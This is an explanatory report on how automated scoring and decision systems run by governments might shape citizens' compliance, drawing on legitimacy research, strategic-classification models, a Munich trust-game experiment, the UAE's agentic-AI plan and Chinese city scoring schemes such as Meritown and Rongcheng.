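# How automated governing systems could shape citizens' behaviour through incentives and perceived neutrality

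## What automated governing systems are and why people obey rules

An automated governing system is software that measures people's conduct or circumstances for a public authority, makes decisions about them and triggers consequences, with little or no human judgement in each case. A speed camera linked to a fines office is a small example. The camera records a car's speed, a program compares it with the limit, and the system sends a penalty notice by post without anyone considering the driver's case. Larger systems work the same way, but they draw on more records and can apply more rewards and penalties. Some Chinese cities, for instance, have given residents points for their behaviour.

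The idea of governing a whole society this way gained popularity in 2013, when the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that feedback loops could regulate better than rule books and inspectors. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) lists his three requirements: a clear outcome, real-time measurement of progress towards it, and adjustment of the rules based on those measurements. O'Reilly's model was the ride-hailing app, where passengers rate drivers and those with poor ratings lose their work. Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue that, when applied to citizens, the scheme amounts to automatically rewarding and penalising individuals, who then change their behaviour to improve their scores.

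Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, wrote the standard academic definition of algorithmic regulation in 2017. She defined it as the sustained and intentional use of algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk, in pursuit of a goal specified beforehand. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, trace the definition to Julia Black, a scholar of regulation, who described any regulatory regime by three functions: setting a standard, gathering information about how people measure up to it, and intervening when they do not. Yeung gave each function two options, which makes eight possible kinds of system. The standard may be fixed, or the system may adapt it. The monitoring may use past records or predictions, and the intervention may be automatic or may be a recommendation to a person.

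Yeung's concept is broader than that of an automated governing system because it includes private firms such as Uber and software that only makes recommendations. Ulbricht and Yeung report that two security researchers, Bellanova and de Goede, object to the concept because agencies hunting for terrorists often have no clear goal set in advance and change what they are looking for as they go.

### Advising, deciding and adjusting

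It matters how much the software does by itself. Suppose a benefits office wants to find claimants who earn more than they declare. It could buy a program that ranks claims by how suspicious they look and leaves a caseworker to open the file, ring the claimant and decide. It could instead let the program stop the payment as soon as recorded earnings pass a threshold. Or it could also let the program change that threshold each month, based on how much money the previous setting recovered.

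With the ranking tool, an official still makes the decision and can answer for it, even if the ranking sways them. If the program stops payments by itself, the only human judgement was in choosing the threshold beforehand. If the program also adjusts the threshold, there may be no person who chose the current rule, and claimants need to know the date to find out which rule applied to them. O'Reilly proposed this self-adjusting kind of regulation.

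Advice and decisions are harder to separate in practice. Ulbricht and Yeung describe risk flagging, in which security software selects individuals, such as air passengers, for closer inspection by human officers. The software formally only advises, because an officer decides what happens next, but by then the flag has already caused the traveller delay and anxiety.

### Four reasons to comply

Compliance means doing what a rule or decision requires, whatever the reason. The definition leaves out motive because people often comply for several reasons at once and, as the legal scholar Yuval Feldman notes, it is hard to tell which one dominates. Feldman (2025) reviews most of the possible motives in *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*

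Of the reasons people obey rules, legal systems have relied most on fear of penalties. A common finding in the literature Feldman surveys is that people respond more to the chance of detection than to the severity of the punishment. Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues, whose work he cites, argue that frequent inspection with small fines works better than rare inspection with large fines when the two carry equivalent economic weight. Software makes frequent inspection cheaper. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, argue that coercion is usually limited by capacity, because threats stop working when the government cannot monitor people, above all for widespread everyday behaviour such as wearing a mask. Software that measures everyone continuously would ease this limit but not remove it. Feldman (2025), in *Technology, Nudges, Reputation, and Voluntary Compliance*, points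 out that even states that used intrusive contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic could not see how people behaved at home, where much of the virus's spread took place.

Feldman thinks rewards and penalties affect people differently, although economists tend to treat them as equal and opposite. A fine brings stigma and sometimes a criminal record, whereas hardly anyone hears about a reward that a person did not get. A government that moves from fines to rewards may therefore meet less resentment for the same sum of money. Researchers have tried payments, lottery prizes, subsidies and praise in settings from tax to fare dodging, though Feldman calls the total evidence somewhat limited.

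Praise works on a further motive, concern for reputation. People will go to some trouble to keep a good name with neighbours, employers and officials. Cristianini and Scantamburlo expect citizens to work at improving a score even where the only reward is social recognition. Such rewards appeal to treasuries because a certificate costs much less than a tax rebate. Software can also determine a person's standing with the state. Feldman describes the use of machine learning to combine accuracy of reporting, legal compliance and ethical conduct into an individual "compliance score", and asks how much a minor lapse should lower the whole score.

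People also obey because they believe the authority is legitimate. Legitimacy is the quality of an authority that gives people reason to accept its decisions. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority has this quality, and people may defer to an authority that lacks it or defy one that has it. Tyler and Mentovich, writing as psychologists and following the sociologist Max Weber, focus on perceived legitimacy, which they divide into a felt obligation to obey and a general trust in the authorities. This belief is useful to a government because people who obey out of conviction do not need to be watched. Penalties and payments, by contrast, work only while someone maintains them. Tyler and Mentovich warn that such incentives can also weaken the reasons people already had for behaving well, so that surveillance creates a need for more surveillance.

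### What Tyler found in Chicago

The best-known evidence that legitimacy affects compliance is in *Why People Obey the Law*, which the American psychologist Tom Tyler first published in 1990. In 1984 interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents and asked what they thought of the city's police and courts, what dealings they had had with either in the past year, and how often they broke various laws. A year later the interviewers re-interviewed a random 804 of them. This let Tyler check whether people whose attitudes had changed had also changed their behaviour, which is more informative than a single survey.

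Tyler found that people who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. Their sense of legitimacy was more closely related to how fair they thought the authorities' procedures were than to whether they got what they wanted. In his later work with Yuen Huo, people who had called the police for help judged them mainly by how they handled the request, even though about 30 per cent said the problem remained unsolved.

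Tyler and Mentovich divide fair procedure into four elements. Voice is the chance to give one's side before a decision is made. Neutrality means deciding without prejudice, using objective information and consistent rules. Respect includes courtesy and regard for a person's rights. Trust is confidence in the decision-maker's intentions. Explanations also matter, because people want to hear what an authority decided and why.

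Tyler and Mentovich acknowledge that in the first round of the Chicago study, all 1,575 people answered "never" when interviewers asked whether they had taken inexpensive items from shops without paying. For the second round, the researchers added finer gradations at the law-abiding end of the scale, such as "almost never", and got more variation. Even so, the study relied on what people were willing to tell a stranger on the telephone.

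Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies from 1990 onwards. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, perceived fair procedure correlated with perceived legitimacy at .47, legitimacy with compliance at .14, and fair procedure with compliance at .10. Squaring .14 shows that only about 2 per cent of the variation in compliance is associated with legitimacy, though an effect that small might still matter to a government with millions of subjects. When Walters and Bolger kept only the studies that followed people over time, they still found a link from fair procedure to compliance through legitimacy, but no direct link.

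Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, are more sceptical. They see a lack of evidence that treating people more fairly causes them to think better of the authorities and then obey more. Their main reason is that people form their view of the law over a lifetime, from family, community and history, so a few encounters with officials are unlikely to change it much. They still favour fair treatment for its own sake. It seems safest to conclude from Tyler that belief in legitimacy and obedience are modestly correlated, and to leave open whether an authority can increase obedience by improving its procedures.

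The effect of fair treatment may also depend on who the authority is. Tyler and Mentovich describe an experiment in which an experimenter wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater treated students of the University of California, Berkeley, disrespectfully. The students' self-esteem fell only when the experimenter wore the Berkeley sweater. Tyler and Mentovich infer that fair treatment matters to people because they learn from it where they stand in their own group, and that its effects weaken when the authority comes from outside the group. The authorities in the Chicago study were police officers and judges. Its 1,575 residents were not asked about computers, and it is unclear whether people would see a computer as part of their group.

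### The plan in the United Arab Emirates

Governments are handing decisions over to automated systems. On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes "autonomous execution and decision-making" and AI that will evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time, which would make it a self-adjusting system. The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. In May, according to the Dubai Media Office, the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and training for 80,000 federal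 employees.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO and a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the plan reckless. They argue that an official's mistake harms one person, while an agent's can harm thousands before anyone notices. Agents also make decisions in sequence, each building on the last, so nobody can trace the cause of the harm by the time it appears. The citizen then has to prove that the machine was wrong.

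Six months later, on 14 October, Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, told a panel in Dubai that no AI agent may make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood, as Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reported. Officials had reviewed all government services and judged that about 70 per cent could tolerate some use of AI. They judged the risk of error too high in the other 30 per cent, which the government is not considering for automation. Al Olama added that every agent must connect to a central "control tower" that logs its actions, and that humans and other agents audit each one.

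The livelihood rule and the 50 per cent target are compatible on these figures, since the target fits inside the 70 per cent. But Al Olama said that the rule applies "especially at this point", while the technology's capabilities remain unknown, so the rule may loosen. Much also depends on what counts as a livelihood. His example of a low-risk task was renewing a passport. Renewing a residence permit may look like similar paperwork, but a migrant worker who loses the permit loses the right to stay and earn. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh had imagined such a case. The plan is about delivering services, and it does not involve scoring citizens or paying them to behave. But it does show that a government is ready to let software make decisions at scale, which until recently was the hardest part of an automated governing system to build.

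### The argument

A state that rules by fear needs police, courts and prisons. An automated governing system might manage with less of all three, if it could make people want to comply or see no point in objecting. Laid out in steps, the argument for that claim is:

1. A score tied to rewards changes behaviour.
2. Public standing adds to the effect cheaply.
3. People see machine decisions as neutral.
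4. People obey decisions that they see as neutral more, and contest them less.
5. People find the influence hard to notice or undo.

Therefore such a system could secure compliance with rules that people have not endorsed.

Rewards and standing could produce a fair amount of compliance even without the other premises. But a reward scheme that everyone can see and anyone can decline is not very different from a shop's loyalty card. The conclusion is troubling because of the claims about neutrality, which describe people who follow a rule they think is foolish because they trust the way the system applies it. This can happen even if the system is not neutral, as long as people believe it is. Ulbricht and Yeung call it plainly mistaken to believe that digital systems offer politically neutral solutions to complex social problems.

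Tyler's research gives the fourth premise some support, though less than it might seem. Neutrality is only one element of fair procedure. If a system is consistent but gives people no hearing or explanation, the lack of voice and respect could cancel out any gain from consistency. The pooled correlations also suggest that the gain in obedience would be modest. The premise's claim about contesting decisions has to be considered separately, because people may let a wrong decision stand either because they trust it or because an appeal is too much trouble.

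The fifth premise is about whether the arrangement lasts. People who can see what is steering them can complain, vote or refuse, and influence they don't notice also raises the question of manipulation. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh worry about a lost causal trail, which would make such influence harder to spot. The logs that Al Olama describes could make it easier to spot if outsiders could read them.

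Each premise could also be true in some setting without all of them being true together. If Tyler and Mentovich are right that payments and penalties weaken people's own reasons for obeying, then the rewards in the first premise might use up the goodwill the fourth relies on, and the government would have to keep paying for compliance it used to get for free.

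## How a scoring rule changes what people do

A scoring rule is the formula that turns recorded behaviour into points or a grade. If benefits depend on the score, people have a reason to raise it, but perhaps not in the way the authority hoped. If a city gives points for volunteering, more people may volunteer, or people may just report volunteering they didn't do.

The usual way to work out which to expect is to treat each person as weighing benefits against costs. Call the person's actions *a*. They produce a score *S(a)*, the score brings benefits worth *V*, and the actions cost *C(a)* in money, time and trouble. The person chooses the actions that make

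*V(S(a)) − C(a)*

as large as possible. The authority sees the record but usually not the actions behind it. What the person thinks of the rule appears nowhere in the formula, so someone who considers the rule foolish will still follow it if that pays. The formula also leaves out people's own reasons for acting well, which a payment can weaken.

### Gaming the record

Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so an admissions office could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, point out that parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The prediction then stops working, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people make it their goal. Hardt and colleagues call this behaviour gaming and apply the word to methods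 that break no rule. In this report, gaming means raising one's score without doing what the authority wants to reward, so it also covers false records.

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant reads it and may alter his record, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he alters the record whenever he can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original records. Since she moves first, she can work out who will alter their records to qualify and set the threshold accordingly. If every family can afford 50 extra books, an office looking for families with 100 should require 150.

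Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is the price of the new record minus the value of the old one, as with books. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the classifier only slightly.

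Because of the higher bar, a family that already owns 100 books must now buy 50 more to get a place it deserved anyway. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to qualified people the "social burden". In a public scheme, this burden would fall on citizens who already behave as the authority wishes, and presumably hardest on those with little money or time to spare.

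### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A city offers a benefit worth 300 to anyone who reaches 100 points. A resident who starts from zero can earn points by volunteering, which costs 4 a point, or by padding the record with hours never worked, which costs 2 a point. Reaching 100 points by volunteering would cost 400 and leave the resident 100 worse off, while padding would cost 200 and leave the resident 100 better off. A resident who cares only about the pay-off will pad the record, and the city will have spent 300 without getting any volunteering.

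The city can respond by raising the benefit, fining people for padding, or both. The resident cares about the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

| Benefit | Expected fine for padding | Gain from real effort | Gain from padding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | −100 | 100 | Pad |
| 300 | 150 | −100 | −50 | Do nothing |
| 450 | 0 | 50 | 250 | Pad |
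| 450 | 250 | 50 | 0 | Real effort |

Real effort has to beat doing nothing, which requires a benefit of at least 400 (at 400 the resident breaks even). It also has to beat padding, which requires an expected fine above 200, the difference between the two costs. The size of the benefit doesn't affect this second comparison, because padders and volunteers receive the same amount. A city with weak inspection therefore can't get real effort by raising the benefit. Inspection alone won't work either while the benefit stays at 300, because the padders would drop out.

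The fine has to exceed 2,000 if the city catches one padder in ten, but only 400 if it catches half of them. Software can make checking cheaper, but a program that only adds up the hours on a form doesn't raise the chance of detection.

Residents also start with different numbers of points. Someone who already volunteers enough for 100 points collects the 300 without changing anything, and has no reason to earn more. Someone with 50 genuine points could get the rest for 200 by effort or 100 by padding. Both options now pay, and an expected fine above 100 for padding is enough to make effort the better one, so a pass mark has the most influence on people who are already close to it.

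### When real effort wins

Hardt and colleagues treat a person's true merit as fixed, so any change to the record is a distortion. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) contrasts this classical approach with newer models, in which the action that changes the record may also improve what the record measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) presents an early model of this kind. A person divides limited effort among several activities, each of which raises one or more records, and an evaluator who sees only the records combines them into a score. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when the evaluator can choose a formula that leads the person to put all their effort into the activities the evaluator wants.

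Their main example is a student whose grade depends on an exam and on homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the exam, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the exam counts, the student will cheat. But to match what an hour of study does for both marks, the student would need 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If the teacher weights the two marks properly, studying is the better use of time, even though it is not the fastest way to raise either mark. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of study in 48 minutes, and no weighting of the marks would make studying worthwhile.

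Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this pattern is general. An evaluator can induce a given kind of effort exactly when nobody can replace it with a mix of other activities that takes less effort and leaves every record at least as good. They also prove that if any formula in which better records never lower the score can induce that effort, a simple weighted sum can too. An authority whose records are easy to fake therefore needs better records or inspection, since a more sophisticated formula would not help.

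The invented city could use this result. Suppose it required 100 points in each of three records that volunteering raises together, and residents had to pad each record separately at 2 a point. Padding all three would cost 600 while volunteering still cost 400, so residents would volunteer for any benefit above 400, without the city having to fine anyone.

To choose its records this way, the authority must know how people's actions affect those records. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) proves that designing rules that encourage real improvement is as hard as discovering which recorded features cause the outcome. Books in the home predict good marks, but a school can't tell from this whether giving a family more books would raise its children's marks. Changing one record can also change another. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*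 (2025) gives the example of a borrower who opens more credit cards, which lowers the percentage of their available credit in use and can change how creditworthy they appear.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which 1,557 people used an app that decided on cash transfers based on how they used their phones, much as commercial lenders there set credit scores. The researchers estimated how hard people found it to change their behaviour to game the decision rule, and designed the rule to account for this. A government could run similar trials, or let software learn from citizens' responses which incentives work.

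A scoring rule that uses badly chosen data can also discourage people from using services they need. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks, who studied a child welfare risk tool that counted a family's use of public services. She argues that such a tool may lead parents to avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of a high risk rating.

All this assumes that people understand the rule and respond to it sensibly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) reports a user study in which people misjudged how much each feature counted, even after an explanation. The errors were largest when the rule had many features or weighted them unevenly. One Chinese city's score had 389 rules, and its residents are unlikely to have weighed them all.

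Hardt and colleagues doubt that an authority can prevent gaming for long by keeping its rule secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. Secrecy also makes it harder for the authority to predict what people will do. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that designing a hidden rule can go wrong when the designer assumes that people have guessed it roughly right.

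### The Munich experiment

*Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2024) reports the most direct test of a social score, in which groups of four strangers played a repeated trust game at the Technical University of Munich in 2022. In each round the computer paired the players at random and gave both partners 10 units of money. The first player could send some of it to the second, who received double the amount and decided how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness. After each round there was a 95 per cent chance of another, so players could not plan to cheat in the last one.

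The game included an "institution" whose goal was for second players to return enough to leave both partners with equal money, which is always three-quarters of what they received. In one condition, it only sent reminders to be fair. In the other two, it also kept a score and converted it into a standing from A to E. The score started at 1,000 and could only fall. A player who received 20 units and returned nothing lost 38 points. First players could look up their partner's standing before deciding how much to send, so a poor standing was likely to cost the second player money.

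Players in the opaque-score condition saw only their standing, while those in the transparent-score condition also saw their points and the point range for each standing. Neither group learned the penalty formula, though both received hints about what counted as fair.

Of 156 participants, Loefflad and colleagues analysed the 148 who passed an attention check.

| | Reminders only | Opaque score | Transparent score |
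|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 47 | 50 | 51 |
| Average share returned | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
| Average earnings per round | 13.14 | 13.42 | 14.95 |

Both scores made people return more, though on average they still fell short of the three-quarters target. At the average share returned in each condition, a player who sent all 10 units would get back 10.4 with reminders only, 11.8 under the opaque score and 13.4 under the transparent one. Although both scores made trusting more profitable, trust rose only under the transparent score. The reason is unclear, but perhaps players were reluctant to rely on a standing when they did not know what it was based on.

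Participants also judged the transparent system more legitimate, more effective and fairer in its procedures than the opaque one. They had earned more under it, which may have influenced their judgement. But when Loefflad and colleagues compared the richest and poorest groups, the two rated the transparent system about equally legitimate, whereas the poorer groups tended to rate the opaque system less legitimate than the richer groups did. An authority that wants people to comply willingly therefore has some reason to disclose how it scores them.

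The transparent score was worse for people with low standing. Under the opaque score, players who checked their partner's standing sent about 3.5 fewer units, out of a possible 10, to a partner with a C than to one with an A, after allowing for other influences. Under the transparent score, the difference was about 6.7 units. Loefflad and colleagues suggest that players who understood the score felt more confident in judging others by it. A low standing may also have been more damning under the transparent score because most players had an A by the end, compared with about a third in the other conditions.

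Most of the participants were students, and 94 per cent gave their age as 30 or below. There were only 39 groups, and participants influenced one another within them, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of participants. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last for years, or whether it would hold among people who were still subject to the score after the session ended.

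The goal was also easy to support, because few people object to sharing money fairly, whereas the argument's conclusion concerns rules that people have not endorsed. The score was nearly impossible to game, because the computer directly recorded the behaviour the institution wanted and nobody could fake a return. With most real records, publishing the details of a score would make it easier both to trust and to game, a trade-off that the Munich design leaves out.

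### Scores that do not respond to behaviour

*Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* (Genevsky, 2025) reports results that at first seem to show the opposite. In three experiments, participants answered questions about their education, finances and moral behaviour, and then received a score of A, B or C or saw the scores of others. Participants believed their own scores reflected their answers, but Genevsky assigned the scores at random and kept them fixed whatever participants did.

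In the first experiment, 1,116 people played in groups of four and chose how much to put into a common pot, which Genevsky tripled and shared equally. They contributed less when they could see one another's scores, and people with an A cut their contributions most. In the second, 773 students played a trust game and sent slightly less when scores were visible, by 0.17 credits out of 10. This is weak evidence that visible scores caused the drop, because the single round without scores always came first. The differences in how students treated high and low scorers were much clearer. Students sent less to low scorers, and returned less to them than to high scorers who had sent the same amount.

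In the third experiment, 557 students rated players whose past contributions they could see. Generosity improved a player's ratings less if the player had a low score, so the score continued to count against the player even when raters had evidence that it was wrong.

The two sets of findings are compatible. In Munich, players could protect a good standing by returning more money, so the score gave them a reason to behave well. Genevsky's participants couldn't change their scores, which only gave them a reason to treat one another differently. A real system would fall between the two. If it updates slowly, makes many errors or counts things people can't change, it will give people little incentive to behave well but still mark some of them as inferior.

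Scores can change behaviour through public ranking or through the money attached to them. The AEA RCT Registry's *Endogenous AI-tocracy* (2024) describes a laboratory trial designed to separate these effects. Groups of four contribute to a common fund while a machine-learning model scores them. In one version the scores only produce a public ranking, and in another a low score also reduces a player's earnings. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

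### When a missing reward is a penalty

In the basic model, an authority creates the same incentive by paying 300 to people who comply as by taking 300 from those who don't, because either way compliance is worth 300 more than the alternative. But the two policies leave people with different amounts of money, and people who think a reward is optional may feel differently about a fine. Whether a reward really is optional depends on how many others receive it.

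Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a city gives a rebate of 300 to every resident with a good score and pays for it with an equal charge on all residents. If one resident in ten qualifies, the charge is 30, so those who qualify gain 270 and the rest lose 30. If nine in ten qualify, the charge is 270, so those who qualify gain 30 and the rest lose 270. The city could still describe this scheme as consisting entirely of rewards, even though fining the remaining tenth 300 each and sharing the proceeds equally among all residents would have the same effect on each resident's finances.

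The same can happen without a charge. A landlord learns little from an applicant who lacks a certificate of good conduct when few people hold one, but may wonder what the applicant did wrong when nearly everyone does. Feldman observed that hardly anyone hears about a reward a person did not get. That no longer applies when nearly everyone has the certificate, and lacking it then carries some of the stigma of a fine.

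Loefflad and Grossklags (2024), in *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions*, tested how people react when they miss out on a benefit. They scored 375 participants at two German universities in a similar trust game, but kept each score private. Participants then imagined that their city had introduced a scoring system in which a good score would bring cultural benefits or a better chance of university admission. People with a bad score would miss out on the benefit but face no explicit punishment. About three-quarters of the participants had a good score.

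People with a bad score rated the system as less legitimate than people with a good score did, but they planned to change their behaviour more. They said that if they played again they would return a share 21 percentage points higher than in their first turn, compared with 2 points higher for people with a good score. Among people with a good score, those who saw the system as more legitimate planned to return more. Loefflad and Grossklags found no such link among people with a bad score, and suggest that this group was responding to something closer to coercion.

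That reading goes a little beyond the data. The benefit was imaginary, and the people with bad scores had more room to improve. There were also only 92 of them, which makes a link with legitimacy harder to detect. But the reading fits the model, in which a person responds to the consequences of a score without having to approve of it. It also limits the comparison between a reward scheme and a shop's loyalty card. A shopper can decline the card and pay the normal price, but a resident can't easily decline a benefit that almost everyone else has, because having it has become normal.

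## Points and perks in Chinese cities

Some Chinese cities have applied a scoring rule to every adult resident, which makes them the closest real counterpart to the invented city that paid for volunteering. China has no national score for individuals, and the original plan for its social credit system did not include one, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS. People outside China often mistake the local schemes for something much larger. In 2018 Mike Pence, then the American vice-president, called China's social credit system Orwellian. The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, describes how foreign observers came to imagine one central system that watched everybody all the time.

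The term "social credit" covers four separate arrangements, according to SCCEI's *Assessing China's “National Model” Social Credit System*, a brief from a research centre at Stanford University. Courts and government agencies keep blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the law. The government runs a financial credit reporting system. Technology firms calculate commercial scores, such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit. Some city governments collect data on residents' behaviour and use it to reward or penalise them. Only 19 of about 330 cities had a scheme of this last kind. Some counts are higher, partly because researchers count different things. Fu and Hou count 62 or more city pilots, but they include cities that only keep lists.

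The most powerful blacklist belongs to the Supreme People's Court and names people who have defaulted on their debts. They are barred from flying, buying property or sending their children to private schools. The Wire China reports that nearly 13 million people were added between 2013 and the end of 2018. Agencies also keep redlists to reward people and companies with good records. The cities that introduced points wanted to influence conduct beyond what the law requires, and a blacklist gives law-abiding people no reason to do more than that.

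### The rules of Meritown

Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas published a detailed study of one city's scoring system in 2024. They call the city Meritown to conceal its identity. It has a million people in north-east China and is considered a national model. Liu and Rona-Tas analysed its 2019 scoring regulation and 45 other policy documents, observed three communities, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

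Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points and a grade of A, on a scale of eight grades from AAA to D. The regulation contains 389 rules, of which 124 reward behaviour and 265 penalise it. Residents with an AAA receive perks such as a discount on their heating bills, while the police monitor those with a D. Residents can appeal against their scores online. These are some of the rules that SCCEI lists:

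| Conduct | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Taking part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| Volunteering for 300 hours | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Tutoring privately while employed as a public school teacher | −20 |
| Heading a firm that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Being convicted of drunk driving | An AAA falls to a B |

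Because all points go into one total, very different acts can cancel out. A resident who loses 50 points for abusing a family member can recover them with 300 hours of volunteering. (SCCEI also gives a rate of 2 points per 10 hours, at which 250 hours would be enough.) The resident then has the same total as someone who did neither. A court would look at intent and circumstances, but the total doesn't record them.

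For 71 severe offences, including drunk driving, the city lowers a resident's grade at once. A quarter of these offences are political, the largest share of any type, and two-thirds of the political ones involve petitioning the local government. Petitioning, or taking a grievance to the authorities, is legal, though local officials often discourage it. If complaining to the government lowers residents' grades, they have a reason to keep quiet about bad rules, including bad scoring rules, and officials may take their silence for consent.

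Existing laws and regulations already covered 66 per cent of the offences and 83 per cent of the severe ones, so for these the score only added a further penalty. The other penalties let the city punish conduct that no law forbade. The city could also change its rules much faster than a legislature can change a law. During the pandemic, it quickly added the penalty for not wearing a mask and the reward for disease control, which was worth twice as much as 300 hours of volunteering. It also added rewards for volunteers during a campaign for civic engagement. Officials made these changes, but residents would have had as much trouble keeping up as if software had made them.

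Government employees had more ways to earn points and reach the top grades than ordinary residents, who mostly relied on small rewards. The city also watched its employees more closely, and deducted points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public. Public servants had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and from 2020 they could earn them only by volunteering.

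Rural residents did worst. SCCEI reports that they faced 28 per cent of the penalties and had 6 per cent of the reward opportunities, while urban residents faced 12 per cent of the penalties and had 48 per cent of the reward opportunities. These are presumably shares of the rules aimed at particular groups, since most of the rules applied to everyone. Under the scoring model, the same heating discount was harder for a villager to earn than for a city dweller.

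### Pen and paper in Rongcheng

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, began scoring its 738,000 residents in 2014. Its scheme, which the media showed more often than any other, used 391 indicators by 2019. A resident lost 5 points for jaywalking, 10 for an extravagant wedding and 50 for spreading negative information on the messaging app WeChat.

*The complex reality of China's social credit system* (Gan) describes how one village in the system collected the data. Yang Qiuyun was one of its ten "information gatherers". She walked round the village every day, writing down her neighbours' good deeds on paper, and kept the completed forms at home. One man got 2 points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop. Another got 30 for giving the village meeting room a television worth 3,000 yuan, then about $445. Two villagers got 10 points each for having a son serving in the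 army in Tibet. High scorers received rice, cooking oil and cash, and the village praised them on its bulletin boards.

On these figures, a villager could earn a point with either four hours of work or a gift worth 100 yuan. A villager without money to spare would have had to work 120 hours to match the television. The points for having a son in the army didn't encourage anyone else to do anything, except perhaps parents whose sons were thinking of enlisting.

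Cities relied on people like Yang because they often couldn't get the data any other way. Liu told The Wire China that most local schemes failed because they could not build a central data infrastructure. An official who collected data for Shandong province said many departments kept records on paper and complained about having to type them in. MERICS calls social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes. It found that even for the blacklists, several sector databases passed on only 10 to 25 per cent of their records to the central ones. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, by Chen and Grossklags (2025), reports more variety, with some cities claiming to use complex models that assess people in real time and others simply adding and subtracting points.

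In Yang's village, she and her colleagues decided what to write down, so the system wasn't automated. Meritown's was only partly automated, since committee staff reported everyday behaviour while other data came from the traffic police and banks. Even if software did all the recording, volunteering could still cancel out abuse and officials could still penalise petitions, because those problems come from the rules. But these schemes can't show how people respond to being judged by a machine, because neighbours often did the judging.

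Human record-keepers also introduce favouritism. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground* (2026) examines a personal scoring scheme in Longshan, a city in northern China, using 2.36 million records of participation from 2019 to 2023, 135 interviews and ten months of observation. The most active and highest-scoring residents were the "dama", older women with plenty of free time and strong connections to the people running the scheme. Some retired or freelance cleaners and maintenance workers also had free time and took part repeatedly, but their scores stayed near zero, mainly because they lacked those connections.

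Chen and Grossklags argue that the technology's rigid and fairly transparent rules make the system harder to game. That may well be true of a traffic fine that goes straight from a police database into the score. It is less convincing for volunteering in Longshan, where staff applied the rules flexibly. Automatic recording could reduce this favouritism, but it could not remove all of the inequality. The scheme's designers had also created a high-scoring city-level channel and a low-scoring community-level one, and most residents had access mainly to the second.

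### What the surveys found

Most Chinese citizens say they approve of social credit. Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics at the Free University of Berlin, led a survey of 2,209 internet users in early 2018. She reports in MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* that 80 per cent approved, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. She acknowledges that people may have answered such questions cautiously under an authoritarian government, but points out that half of respondents chose strong approval.

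These figures mostly reflect views of commercial scores or of social credit in general. More than 80 per cent of respondents used a commercial system, usually Sesame Credit. Of those who lived in a place with a government pilot, only 11 per cent knew they were part of one. The survey therefore can't establish that residents of scored cities approved of how their own government scored them.

Approval was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, and among older people. *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (Kostka, 2019) suggests that the advantaged groups associated social credit with benefits and honest dealing more than with a loss of privacy. They also had better access to perks such as renting without a deposit. A separate survey by Liu also found high support among advantaged groups, but SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* reports that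 members of the Communist Party and others with close ties to the state were less supportive, possibly because they resented the extra scrutiny, as Meritown's civil servants would have had good reason to do.

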